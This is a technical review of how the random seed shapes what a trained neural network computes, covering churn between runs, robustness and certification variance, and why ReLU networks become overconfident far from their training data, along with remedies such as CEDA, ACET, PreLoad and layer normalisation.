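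Belrose and Scherlis trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and 4,810 parameters on small images of handwritten digits. After 25 passes through the data, its training loss was close to zero. About 3,000 of the singular values were extremely close to 1, with nearly identical singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$. Roughly 500 were above 1, some by orders of magnitude, and about 750 were below 1.

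They call the 3,000 directions the bulk. The Jacobian strictly describes only small changes, but along a typical bulk direction its prediction held for changes up to 1,000 units long. Along the direction with the largest singular value, the prediction failed at a length between 0.1 and 1.

Belrose and Scherlis tested the effect of the bulk by shifting the trained weights along one direction at a time and measuring the change in the output probabilities. On test digits, shifts along bulk directions had virtually no effect, while shifts along other directions had a noticeable one. On white noise, in which every pixel value is random, bulk shifts had about as much effect as the others. On digits with inverted brightness, bulk shifts also no longer had dramatically less effect than the others. Two networks that differ only along the bulk can therefore give the same answers on every test digit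 but different outputs on white noise. Because the experiment measured only probabilities, it doesn't show how often the predicted label would change.

A related calculation on an untrained network counted the directions in weight space that left its outputs almost unchanged across a whole set of images. There were 597 such directions for the test digits and 65 for white noise. There are also 65 independent ways to add the same amount to all ten logits (one for each hidden unit, plus a constant), and these probably account for the white-noise count, because the softmax cancels any such addition whatever the input. The other 500 or so directions barely affected the outputs on digits but did affect the outputs on noise. The 597 directions for digits overlapped strongly with the bulk.

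The bulk depends on the structure of the images. When Belrose and Scherlis replaced the training digits with white noise, very few singular values were close to 1. Shuffling the digits' labels had much less effect, and the bulk directions still largely matched the original ones. Networks that started from different seeds also had similar bulks, which overlapped far more than random sets with the same number of directions. The training images thus largely determine which combinations of weights remain free to take their values from the seed.

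The main limit of this work is the size of network it can handle. Belrose and Scherlis also computed the singular values for LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 61,706 weights, trained on MNIST. Most were again very close to 1. But the calculation took hundreds of days of processor time and did not yield the directions, so they could not test how the directions affect the network's outputs on unfamiliar images. The matrix grows with the square of the number of weights, so for ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier with about 25 million weights, it would have some 600 trillion entries. For networks of that size, researchers instead train several copies and compare their outputs.

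### Disagreement on ordinary test images

The simplest comparison is the disagreement rate, which many papers call churn. It is the share of test images that two networks label differently. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured it over ten runs on each of five image collections. The runs differed in their starting weights, the order of examples and the random cropping or flipping of training images. The last two columns of the table split the disagreement into two parts, calculated from the paper's separate rates for correctly and incorrectly labelled images.

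| Images | Mean accuracy | Disagreement between two runs | One right, one wrong | Both wrong, with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.2% | 14.3% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 73.3% | 26.8% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| iNaturalist (species) | 61.0% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 15.5% |

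On ImageNet, two runs differ on which images they get right in 8.9% of cases, yet the standard deviation of their accuracy is only 0.11 percentage points. Gains and losses on individual images mostly cancel. Suppose that the seed's effects on different images are independent. If exactly one of two runs is right on a share $q$ of $n$ test images, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.089}{2 \times 50{,}000}} \approx 0.09 \text{ percentage points},$$

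close to the measured value. A small spread in accuracy therefore says little about whether two networks compute the same function.

Networks that rarely disagree on labels can still differ in their logits. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 100 small networks to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. For each test image, they recorded the logit gap, the difference between the two logits. Some networks had similar accuracy and similar disagreement with the average of the other networks, but different distributions of logit gaps. One network had more images with gaps near zero, where a smaller change in the logits can reverse the label.

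### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different random seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test set, but it reached 2.4 points on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted versions of the same photographs that people can still recognise. Independent effects of the seed on individual images cannot explain the larger spread, because they would mostly cancel in the average.

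If the seed affected each image independently, the standard deviation of accuracy over 50,000 images would be at most $1/(2\sqrt{50{,}000})$, or 0.22 percentage points. The measured spread is about ten times larger, so some networks must handle the corruption better across many images. A network's accuracy on clean images did not predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. Pairs of networks also disagreed more often on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed from unusual angles, than on the ImageNet test set.

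Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall measured agreement on images even further from the training data in *Let's Agree to Agree* (2020). They gave the same inputs to 27 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and recorded the largest share of networks that chose the same label for each input. Agreement was highest on ImageNet test photographs, followed by photographs of indoor scenes, computer-generated images and Gaussian noise. Agreement on noise was still higher than random labelling would produce. Hacohen and colleagues suggest using low agreement to detect unfamiliar inputs. Other researchers have built images to make two networks disagree.

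Differences between seeds can also grow on unfamiliar data in tasks other than image recognition. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. Performance varied more across five seeds as the test data became less like the training data, although the overall pattern of decline was the same for every seed.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, looked at the space between images. They chose three CIFAR-10 training photographs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and labelled points on the plane through them:

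$$x = x_1 + a(x_2 - x_1) + b(x_3 - x_1).$$

Most of these points are blends of the three photographs and look like overlapping transparencies. The reproducibility score for a pair of networks is the share of points that both networks label the same way. Somepalli and colleagues averaged this score over 500 planes, with 2,500 points on each.

Two runs of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, disagreed on 16.3% of the points on the planes. This is well above the rate possible on test images, which is at most about 9.4%, because the runs had a mean test accuracy of 95.3% and two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Some of the disagreement on the planes is harmless, because a half-and-half blend of a frog and an airplane has no correct label.

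They also drew planes through images made by shuffling the pixels of photographs or choosing every pixel at random. The regions in these planes were large and simple, and often a single class filled the plane. A DenseNet, another convolutional network, labelled all the random-pixel images as birds. A vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns to combine information from them, labelled them as frogs or automobiles. These plots compare architectures, so they do not show whether another seed would have produced the same class.

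Somepalli and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the uniformity. Let $f$ be a network output between 0 and 1, such as one class probability, for images of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose that $f$ changes by at most $L/\sqrt n$ per unit of distance. Then for an image of uniformly random pixels, $f$ lies within $t$ of its median value with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{L}{\pi t \sqrt n}\, e^{-\pi n t^2 / L^2}.$$

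For CIFAR-10 images, with $L = 5$ and $t = 0.1$, this is 99.4%, so almost all static gives nearly the same output. The theorem does not determine what that output is.

The assumption is strong. With $L = 5$, the probability can change by at most 0.09 per unit of distance. Yet a worst-case perturbation less than one unit long can often take a trained classifier from near certainty in one class to near certainty in another. Such a change requires $L$ to be at least about 55, and with $L$ that large the formula guarantees nothing at $t = 0.1$. The theorem may describe typical behavior far from photographs, but it does not prove that an ordinary trained network must behave this way.

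### Certified robustness across seeds

The largest reported effect of the seed concerns worst-case perturbations. A classifier is certifiably robust at an input $x$, for a stated limit $\epsilon$, if a proof exists that its label stays the same for every input $x'$ with

$$|x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every pixel } j.$$

This limits the largest change to any single pixel, while the boundary distance defined earlier measures the total length of a change. There are infinitely many possible perturbed images, so testing them one by one cannot complete the proof. Instead, a program called a verifier calculates bounds on the logits that hold for all permitted changes at once. If the bounds are too loose to be conclusive, it splits the problem into smaller cases. Certified robustness is the share of test inputs for which the verifier completes a proof.

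Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds and tried to certify 100 images for each network. At $\epsilon = 0.007$, the mean certified robustness was 54.3%, and the best and worst networks were 83 percentage points apart. The standard deviation was about 29 percentage points for certified robustness, compared with 0.1 for ordinary accuracy.

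The two figures come from different experiments. The 0.1% is from an earlier study by Picard, who trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Le and Cao's own MNIST networks had a smaller standard deviation in accuracy, 0.057 points, but training stopped once a network reached 99.4% test accuracy, which left little room for the accuracies to differ.

The spread between networks also depends on $\epsilon$. Mean certified robustness fell from 81.6% at $\epsilon = 0.006$ to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. If one network's images typically tolerate changes 0.001 larger than another's, a difference of about one-seventh, the two networks' certified robustness at $\epsilon = 0.007$ would differ by roughly 30 points. The spread would be small near $\epsilon = 0$, where almost every image would pass for every network, and at a large $\epsilon$, where almost none would. The figure of 28.8%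 therefore does not mean that the distance to the decision boundary varies by nearly that much.

The verifier stopped after five minutes per image, so an image without a certificate may still be robust. Some networks may also be harder to verify without being less robust.

The difference between the MNIST networks is nonetheless real. Independent effects on 100 images could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. When Le and Cao split the images into two halves, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For ordinary accuracy, they cite an experiment by Jordan in which the correlation between two test sets was 0.03. That fits the calculation for ImageNet, in which small accuracy differences come from independent gains and losses.

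The evidence is weaker on a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars. At five of the six limits tested, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, only slightly above what independent effects could produce. At the sixth, it was 11.8 points. The correlation between the two halves ranged from 0.31 to 0.83.

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that reported, without confidence intervals, improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 percentage points. They argue that a lucky seed could account for such gains. However, Le and Cao used ordinary training for their own networks, while most of the surveyed papers propose methods designed to increase robustness. The spread across seeds under those methods could be larger or smaller.

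### Seed, architecture and training procedure

A seed usually controls several random choices, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues separated their effects for a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10. When all the choices varied, two runs on a CPU disagreed on 8.0% of test images. Giving both runs the same order of examples barely changed this, to 7.9%, while giving them the same starting weights reduced it to 5.7%. Fixing both removed all disagreement on the CPU. On GPUs, which most researchers use for training, the runs still disagreed on 3.7% of images, because GPUs do not always perform the same calculation in exactly the same way.

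Tiny numerical differences had therefore grown during training until they changed hundreds of labels, so repeating a seed does not always reproduce a network. The differences may grow because some singular values of the training Jacobian are far above 1.

How much each of these random choices matters depends on the measure and the stage of training. In their experiment, Banerjee and colleagues found that the starting weights contributed less than the order of examples to early differences in the logit gaps. After 50 passes through the data, they could no longer clearly separate the contributions.

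Networks with different architectures normally have different seeds too, so the baseline for comparing them has to be the agreement between two runs of the same architecture. Somepalli and colleagues made this comparison for seven architectures. The convolutional networks all produced similar decision regions. A fully connected network, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (which alternates between combining information across patches and within them) differed from the convolutional networks and from one another. On one plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, the transformer and the MLP-Mixer had a region labelled "automobile" that the convolutional networks lacked, and this region persisted across seeds.

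The scores for pairs of runs with different seeds also depend on the training procedure. Adam and SGD are common optimisers, and SAM modifies SGD to look for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Architecture | Agreement with Adam | Agreement with SGD | Agreement with SGD and SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% |
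| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% |

Higher agreement did not always come with higher accuracy. When trained with SGD, the MLP-Mixer was right on 82.0% of test images and the transformer on 75.5%, but the transformer's decision regions were more reproducible.

Distillation also changes the training procedure. It trains a student network to match the outputs of an already trained teacher. Students' decision regions were almost always closer to their teacher's than those of networks with the same architecture and starting weights but ordinary training, so the teacher's probabilities give the student information about the decision regions that the labels alone do not.

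The effect of the seed also depends on a network's size. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels, then trained versions of ResNet-18 with different numbers of filters per layer. Agreement between seeds fell sharply at around the size where the network could just fit most of the training set, and the decision regions broke into many small pieces. Much narrower and much wider networks were more reproducible. Widening the network beyond this critical size also increased the distance from an image to the decision boundary in a random direction, which should make the network less sensitive to random noise.

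Weight decay removes traces of the starting weights, which could reduce disagreement between networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, adding it lowered disagreement from 8.4% to 5.7%. But it also lowered the error rate from 8.4% to 6.0%, leaving fewer mistakes on which the networks could differ. The drop in disagreement may therefore be due entirely to higher accuracy.

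### What different runs have in common

There is also strong evidence that, for ordinary images, separate runs learn much the same thing. Hacohen and colleagues followed their 27 ResNet-50 networks throughout training. At almost every stage, most images were classified correctly by nearly all the networks or by almost none. If the networks had learned independently, the share of networks that classified an image correctly would have been close to the average accuracy for most images.

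Each image's score was how early the networks learned it, averaged over a group of networks. Scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. Averaging smooths out the peculiarities of single runs, so any two individual networks would match less closely. A classifier that adds up many simple linear rules learned CIFAR-10 images in a noticeably different order from neural networks, with a correlation of 0.35, so some images are easy specifically for neural networks.

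Whether networks with different seeds learn examples in a similar order depends on the data. The shared order disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues assigned random labels to photographs, although the networks still learned every training label. It also disappeared when the task was to separate two heavily overlapping clouds of random points. In both cases, the data contained no pattern that the networks could readily find.

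These networks even share many of their mistakes. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that when one ImageNet network mislabels an image, another run gives it the same wrong label 55% of the time. If their errors were independent, the two would almost never agree on one of the 999 wrong labels. The geometry around test images is also fairly stable across seeds. In the MNIST experiments of *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), distances to the decision boundary varied less between seeds than between images.

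### Averaging several networks

A standard way to reduce the influence of the seed is to train several networks and average their outputs, forming an ensemble. Write the output of the network with seed $s$ as

$$f_s(x) = m(x) + \delta_s(x),$$

where $m(x)$ is the mean over all possible seeds and $\delta_s(x)$ is the part peculiar to one run. If $\delta_s(x)$ has variance $v(x)$, the average of $M$ independent networks has variance $v(x)/M$. Two ensembles of 25 networks each would typically differ by one-fifth as much as two single networks. They would still disagree on inputs for which $m(x)$ is itself close to a tie.

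Averaging can also reduce sensitivity to noise. If the second weight of the linear model trained on the points $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ starts as a Gaussian value with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the average of 100 such models has a second weight of about $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$. With the noise used in that example, a model whose second weight is 2 misclassifies 18.6% of inputs, while the average misclassifies about 2.5%.

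The experiments with real networks used ordinary test images. Banerjee and colleagues found that an ensemble produced fewer very small and very large logit gaps than individual networks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a single student to match the average of two teachers, to avoid running several networks for every new image. Two students trained this way in separate runs disagreed on 18.9% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 26.8% for ordinary networks. On ImageNet, the students disagreed on 12.9% of images, compared with 15.2% for ordinary networks.

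Training two networks together, with a penalty for differing outputs, worked even better. Two networks from different pairs disagreed on 17.7% of CIFAR-100 images and 11.5% of ImageNet images. Training a pair took twice the computation of training one network, while training two teachers and their student took three times the computation.

*Anti-Distillation* (2020) points out that ensembles sometimes reduce accuracy. The student networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues were more accurate than ordinary networks on four of the five datasets but 0.2 points less accurate on ImageNet.

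Averaging leaves $m(x)$ unchanged, so it cannot correct errors that all runs share. By the figures above, two ImageNet networks give the same wrong label to about 13% of test images. If nearly every seed leads to the same mistake on a noisy image, a larger ensemble will make that mistake more consistently.

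## ReLU networks far from the training data

The random seed affects a network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs, but very far from the training data, the architecture produces the same pattern whatever the seed. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input eventually drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 1.

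### An affine function on each region

While the list of active units stays the same, every ReLU in the network just multiplies its input by 1 or 0. The network is then a chain of affine maps (a linear map plus a constant), and such a chain is itself affine. For one hidden layer with weights $W_1$ and constants $b_1$, followed by an output layer with $W_2$ and $b_2$,

$$f(x) = W_2 D\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = \underbrace{(W_2 D W_1)}_{V}\,x + \underbrace{(W_2 D b_1 + b_2)}_{c},$$

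where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one.

All inputs that share a list of active units form a polytope, a convex and possibly unbounded region with flat sides. Each unit's state confines the input to one side of a flat boundary. This is also true in deeper layers, because their inputs are affine functions of $x$ as long as the earlier units do not switch. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ lists, so the number of polytopes is finite. Convolutions, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and the usual forms of pooling preserve this structure.

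*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ReLU network with one input, trained to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Inside that range, the network approximates the curve with short straight segments. Beyond the last breakpoint, it continues in a straight line with a slope of about 6, so at $x = 6$ it outputs roughly 27 instead of 36.

### Confidence along a ray

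The inputs $x = au$, where $u$ is a fixed unit vector, move away from the origin along a ray as the distance $a$ grows. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, because the region contains the segment between any two of its points. There are finitely many regions, so the ray crosses only finitely many boundaries and eventually stays in a single unbounded polytope.

There the logits are affine in distance. If $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$, then

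$$f_k(au) = a\,(v_k \cdot u) + c_k.$$

Let $k$ be the class with the largest slope $v_k \cdot u$. Its probability is

$$p_k(au) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-a\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot u \,-\, (c_k - c_j)}}.$$

Every exponent tends to minus infinity, so the probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ be identical in any region. If the two leading classes had identical rows, the gap between their logits would stay constant however far the ray went. If the rows differ, two classes can have equal slopes only for directions in a lower-dimensional subspace, which is why the theorem holds for "almost every" direction. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network having identical rows unless its output is constant.

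Very small networks occasionally give constant output far from the training data. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 one-input networks with the GELU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, and the outputs of 14 grew without limit in both directions. In the remaining network, all the input weights were positive, so for large negative inputs every unit's output approached zero and the network's output approached a constant.

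Suppose there are two classes and the logit difference between them in the final region is $0.2a - 1$. The confidence is then 50% at $a = 5$, 73% at $a = 10$ and 99.99% at $a = 50$. Temperature scaling, a common way to reduce overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant. Dividing by 10 here increases the distance at which confidence reaches 99.9% from about 40 to about 350, but confidence still approaches 1 as $a$ grows.

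At such distances, networks trained from different seeds can be highly confident and still disagree. The linear model trained on the points $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ is again an example, because its second weight keeps the starting value set by the seed. If the model's output is the logit difference between the two classes, then at the input $(1, 50)$ a second weight of 0.2 gives $1 + 10 = 11$, while a second weight of −0.2 gives $1 - 10 = -9$. Both models are more than 99.9% confident, but in opposite labels.

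Averaging these two networks' probabilities would give about 50%, a useful warning. But if all members of an ensemble favour the same class, the average also tends to 100%. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved that an ensemble's confidence, and several other measures of its uncertainty, generally settle at fixed values as an input moves away from the training data. Beyond some distance, these measures therefore give almost no further information about how unusual the input is.

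They also showed that enlarging a single input value can drive one network's confidence to 1. This requires the entries of $V$ for that value to differ between classes and $V$ to contain no zeros. In a two-dimensional example, about 6.3% of the plotted points violated the condition on zeros. The result matters for tables of measurements, such as hospital records, where one mistyped number can be thousands of times too large.

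### Why radial basis functions behave differently

A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from the distances between the input and the training examples:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{n} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}.$$

The weights $\alpha_{kl}$ come from training, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Far from every example, the exponentials and therefore the logits are close to zero, so the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability near $1/K$.

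Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training example, and let $A$ be the largest value of $\sum_l |\alpha_{kl} - \alpha_{jl}|$ for any two classes $k$ and $j$. Every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right).$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a distance of 2.64 is enough. Because $A$ appears inside a logarithm, even very large weights only slightly extend the area where the network is confident. A ReLU unit's output does not decay in this way, and it can grow in proportion to distance once the unit is active along a ray.

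### Images have bounded pixel values

Hein and colleagues state that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. The theorem therefore does not contradict the opposite finding in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), that outputs on unfamiliar images often approach a constant.

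To see how far inputs must be scaled before a network becomes overconfident, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform random noise by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. They then clipped the scaled images to valid pixel values and counted how many the network still classified with confidence above 95%. The table compares ordinary training with ACET, a method they designed to lower confidence on noise.

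| Training images | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Above 95% after clipping, ordinary | Above 95% after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | $3.0 \times 10^{15}$ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

A uniform noise image the size of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about $\sqrt{3072/3} = 32$, so scaling it by the factor of 8.1 gives a length of about 259. An entirely white image has a length of only 55, and noise with standard deviation 0.1 moves a photograph by about 5.5 units. The limit in the theorem therefore gives little information about a moderately noisy photograph.

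Clipping still left almost all of the ordinary networks' predictions overconfident. When the scaling factor is 8.1, clipping sets all pixel values above 0.12 to 1, which is about 88% of the pixels. The result is a valid input image that is mostly saturated, with scattered darker values.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on more ordinary unfamiliar images. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing each pixel at random, then blurred the result and stretched its contrast. In a harder test, they started from such an image and searched for a change of up to 0.3 per pixel that would maximize confidence.

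They proposed two training methods to lower confidence on these images. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of each training batch with noise images and adds the penalty

$$\max_{k}\, \log p_k(z)$$

for each noise image $z$. The penalty is lowest when all classes have equal probability. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) applies the same penalty to the most confident image that a 40-step search can find within 0.3 per pixel of $z$. The table gives the mean confidence of the resulting networks.

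| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| MNIST | MNIST test images | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
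| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 78.7% | 75.2% |
| MNIST | Clothing | 65.4% | 37.3% | 23.9% |
| MNIST | Noise | 46.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| MNIST | Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |

Ordinary networks were less confident on noise than on test images, but the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise was still 82.5%, far above the 10% that would indicate complete uncertainty among ten classes. Training with either CEDA or ACET lowered confidence on noise to 10%, although the test noise was generated the same way as the training noise. On altered noise, ACET still kept the CIFAR-10 network's confidence low, but CEDA did not.

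CEDA and ACET lowered confidence on noise, but neither lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs have much the same texture and structure as its training images. Accuracy changed little with either method. The CIFAR-10 error rate was 8.87% with ordinary training and with CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. On MNIST, it rose from 0.51% with ordinary training to 0.74% with CEDA and 0.66% with ACET.

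The theorem still applies to networks trained with CEDA or ACET, because they are still piecewise affine. On CIFAR-10, ACET raised the scaling factor needed for near certainty from 8.1 to 45.3, but preventing overconfidence at all distances requires a different output rule or architecture.

### Output rules that lower confidence far away

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) accounted for uncertainty in the weights of a two-class network by replacing the fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution. They showed that doing this in the last layer alone is enough to keep the network's confidence from approaching 1 as inputs move farther and farther from the training data.

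In the example with logit difference $0.2a - 1$, suppose that the slope of 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.1. Their approximation replaces the logit difference by

$$z(a) = \frac{0.2a - 1}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,(0.1a)^2}}.$$

The numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to $a$, so $z$ approaches 3.19 and the confidence approaches 96%. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit would be 83%.

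A limit of 96% is still high for an input unlike anything in the training data. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), the same researchers added infinitely many ReLU features to the model, which makes the variance of the output grow with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The denominator then grows faster than the numerator, so the confidence falls to 50%.

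Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, instead trained a second network to estimate the probability $q(x)$ that an input belongs to the training distribution. The final output is

$$p_k(x) = q(x)\,p_k^{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K},$$

where $p_k^{\text{in}}$ is the ordinary classifier's probability. All output weights of the second network are negative. As its hidden units grow with distance, its score can only fall, so $q$ tends to 0 and each class probability to $1/K$.

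Another remedy is to add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. With an ordinary logit, this gives no guarantee, because the extra class is just one more affine function and another class may have a steeper slope. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solved this with a method called PreLoad, in which the extra logit is

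$$f_{K+1}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, G_i(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0.$$

Here $G_i(x)$ are the values in the last hidden layer. The ordinary logits are linear in these values, which grow at most in proportion to distance. The extra logit grows with their squares and eventually overtakes the others in almost every direction.

The extra class may take over only far from the training data. Suppose that at distance $a$ the leading class has a logit of $0.2a - 1$, the other class has a logit of 0 and the extra class has a logit of $0.001a^2 - 5$. The extra class then takes over only at a distance of about 218, and between about 40 and 200 the network still gives the leading class a probability close to 1. Rashid and colleagues therefore also trained the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images, so that it would respond to unfamiliar inputs closer to the data.

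They compared PreLoad with an ordinary extra class and with Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to give all classes equal probability on the miscellaneous images. For each method, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary test images and measured the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepted. The figures are for CIFAR-10, and the last column averages over six collections of other images and noise.

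| Method | Random noise multiplied by 10,000 | Unfamiliar images and noise with valid pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0% | 51.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| Extra class, ordinary logit | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad | 0.0% | 6.0% |

The 20% for the ordinary extra class has an error bar of 20 points over five runs, as one complete failure and four complete successes would produce, so whether this class works far from the training data appears to depend on the seed. On valid images, the two kinds of extra class performed about equally well, so the gain there came from training on additional images, not from the squared logit.

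### Normalisation layers

Many current networks contain layers that rescale their internal values, and whether the theorem applies depends on the type of layer. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, uses averages stored during training on new inputs, so it acts on them as a fixed affine map. The network therefore remains piecewise affine, and its confidence can still tend to 1.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values for the current input and divides by their standard deviation. If those values have the form $as + t$ for fixed vectors $s$ and $t$, then for large $a$ the normalised result approaches the result for $s$ alone. In a network without connections that bypass this layer, the logits therefore approach finite values along the ray. Rashid and colleagues point out that such a network cannot become arbitrarily confident.

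Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved a stronger result in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence under squared error. With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the output averaged over starting weights is bounded across all inputs. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. The guarantee depends on how training selects the weights, since other weights with equally low training loss can give outputs of any size.

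In one experiment, networks were trained to predict a structural property of proteins and then tested on proteins larger than any in the training data. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance on these larger proteins, compared with 31% for networks without it. But layer normalisation can reduce accuracy when the true function is a straight line, because the network's bounded output levels off, while an ordinary ReLU network can continue the line correctly.

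Transformers contain many normalisation layers, but their residual connections carry unnormalised values around them. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) showed that these internal layers alone do not bound the output. Standard transformers also have a final normalisation just before the output layer, which does bound it. In the paper's experiments, transformers' predictions of polynomial values levelled off at fixed limits when the true values left the training range. Retraining without the final normalisation removed the limits, but errors outside the training range still grew sharply.

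This kind of bound prevents a classifier's confidence from tending to 1, but the confidence can still be extremely close to 1. A normalised vector of $d$ values has a length of at most $\sqrt d$, before any learned rescaling. If $d = 768$, a common size, and the output weights for two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the logit difference can reach $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. At that difference, the less likely class has a probability of about one in a trillion.

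## Outputs that approach a constant on unfamiliar inputs

Scaling an input up eventually drives the confidence of an ordinary ReLU network towards 1. Confidence often falls, however, when inputs stay a normal size but look less and less like the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed in 2016 that classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar images than on test images. Kang and colleagues proposed more generally that a network's output tends to approach a fixed value as inputs become less familiar. This value is close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises average training loss if the network must ignore its input.

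### The optimal constant solution

For training labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a loss $\ell$, the optimal constant solution is

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f, y_i).$$

The inputs do not appear in this formula, so the answer depends only on the labels and the loss. For cross-entropy, let $\pi_k$ be the share of training examples in class $k$. A network that always outputs the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ has an average loss of

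$$-\sum_k \pi_k \log p_k \;=\; -\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k \;+\; \sum_k \pi_k \log\frac{\pi_k}{p_k}.$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the network. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The best constant output therefore equals the class frequencies. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so its optimal constant solution gives each class a probability of 10%. Any ten equal logits produce this output, and its average loss is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$.

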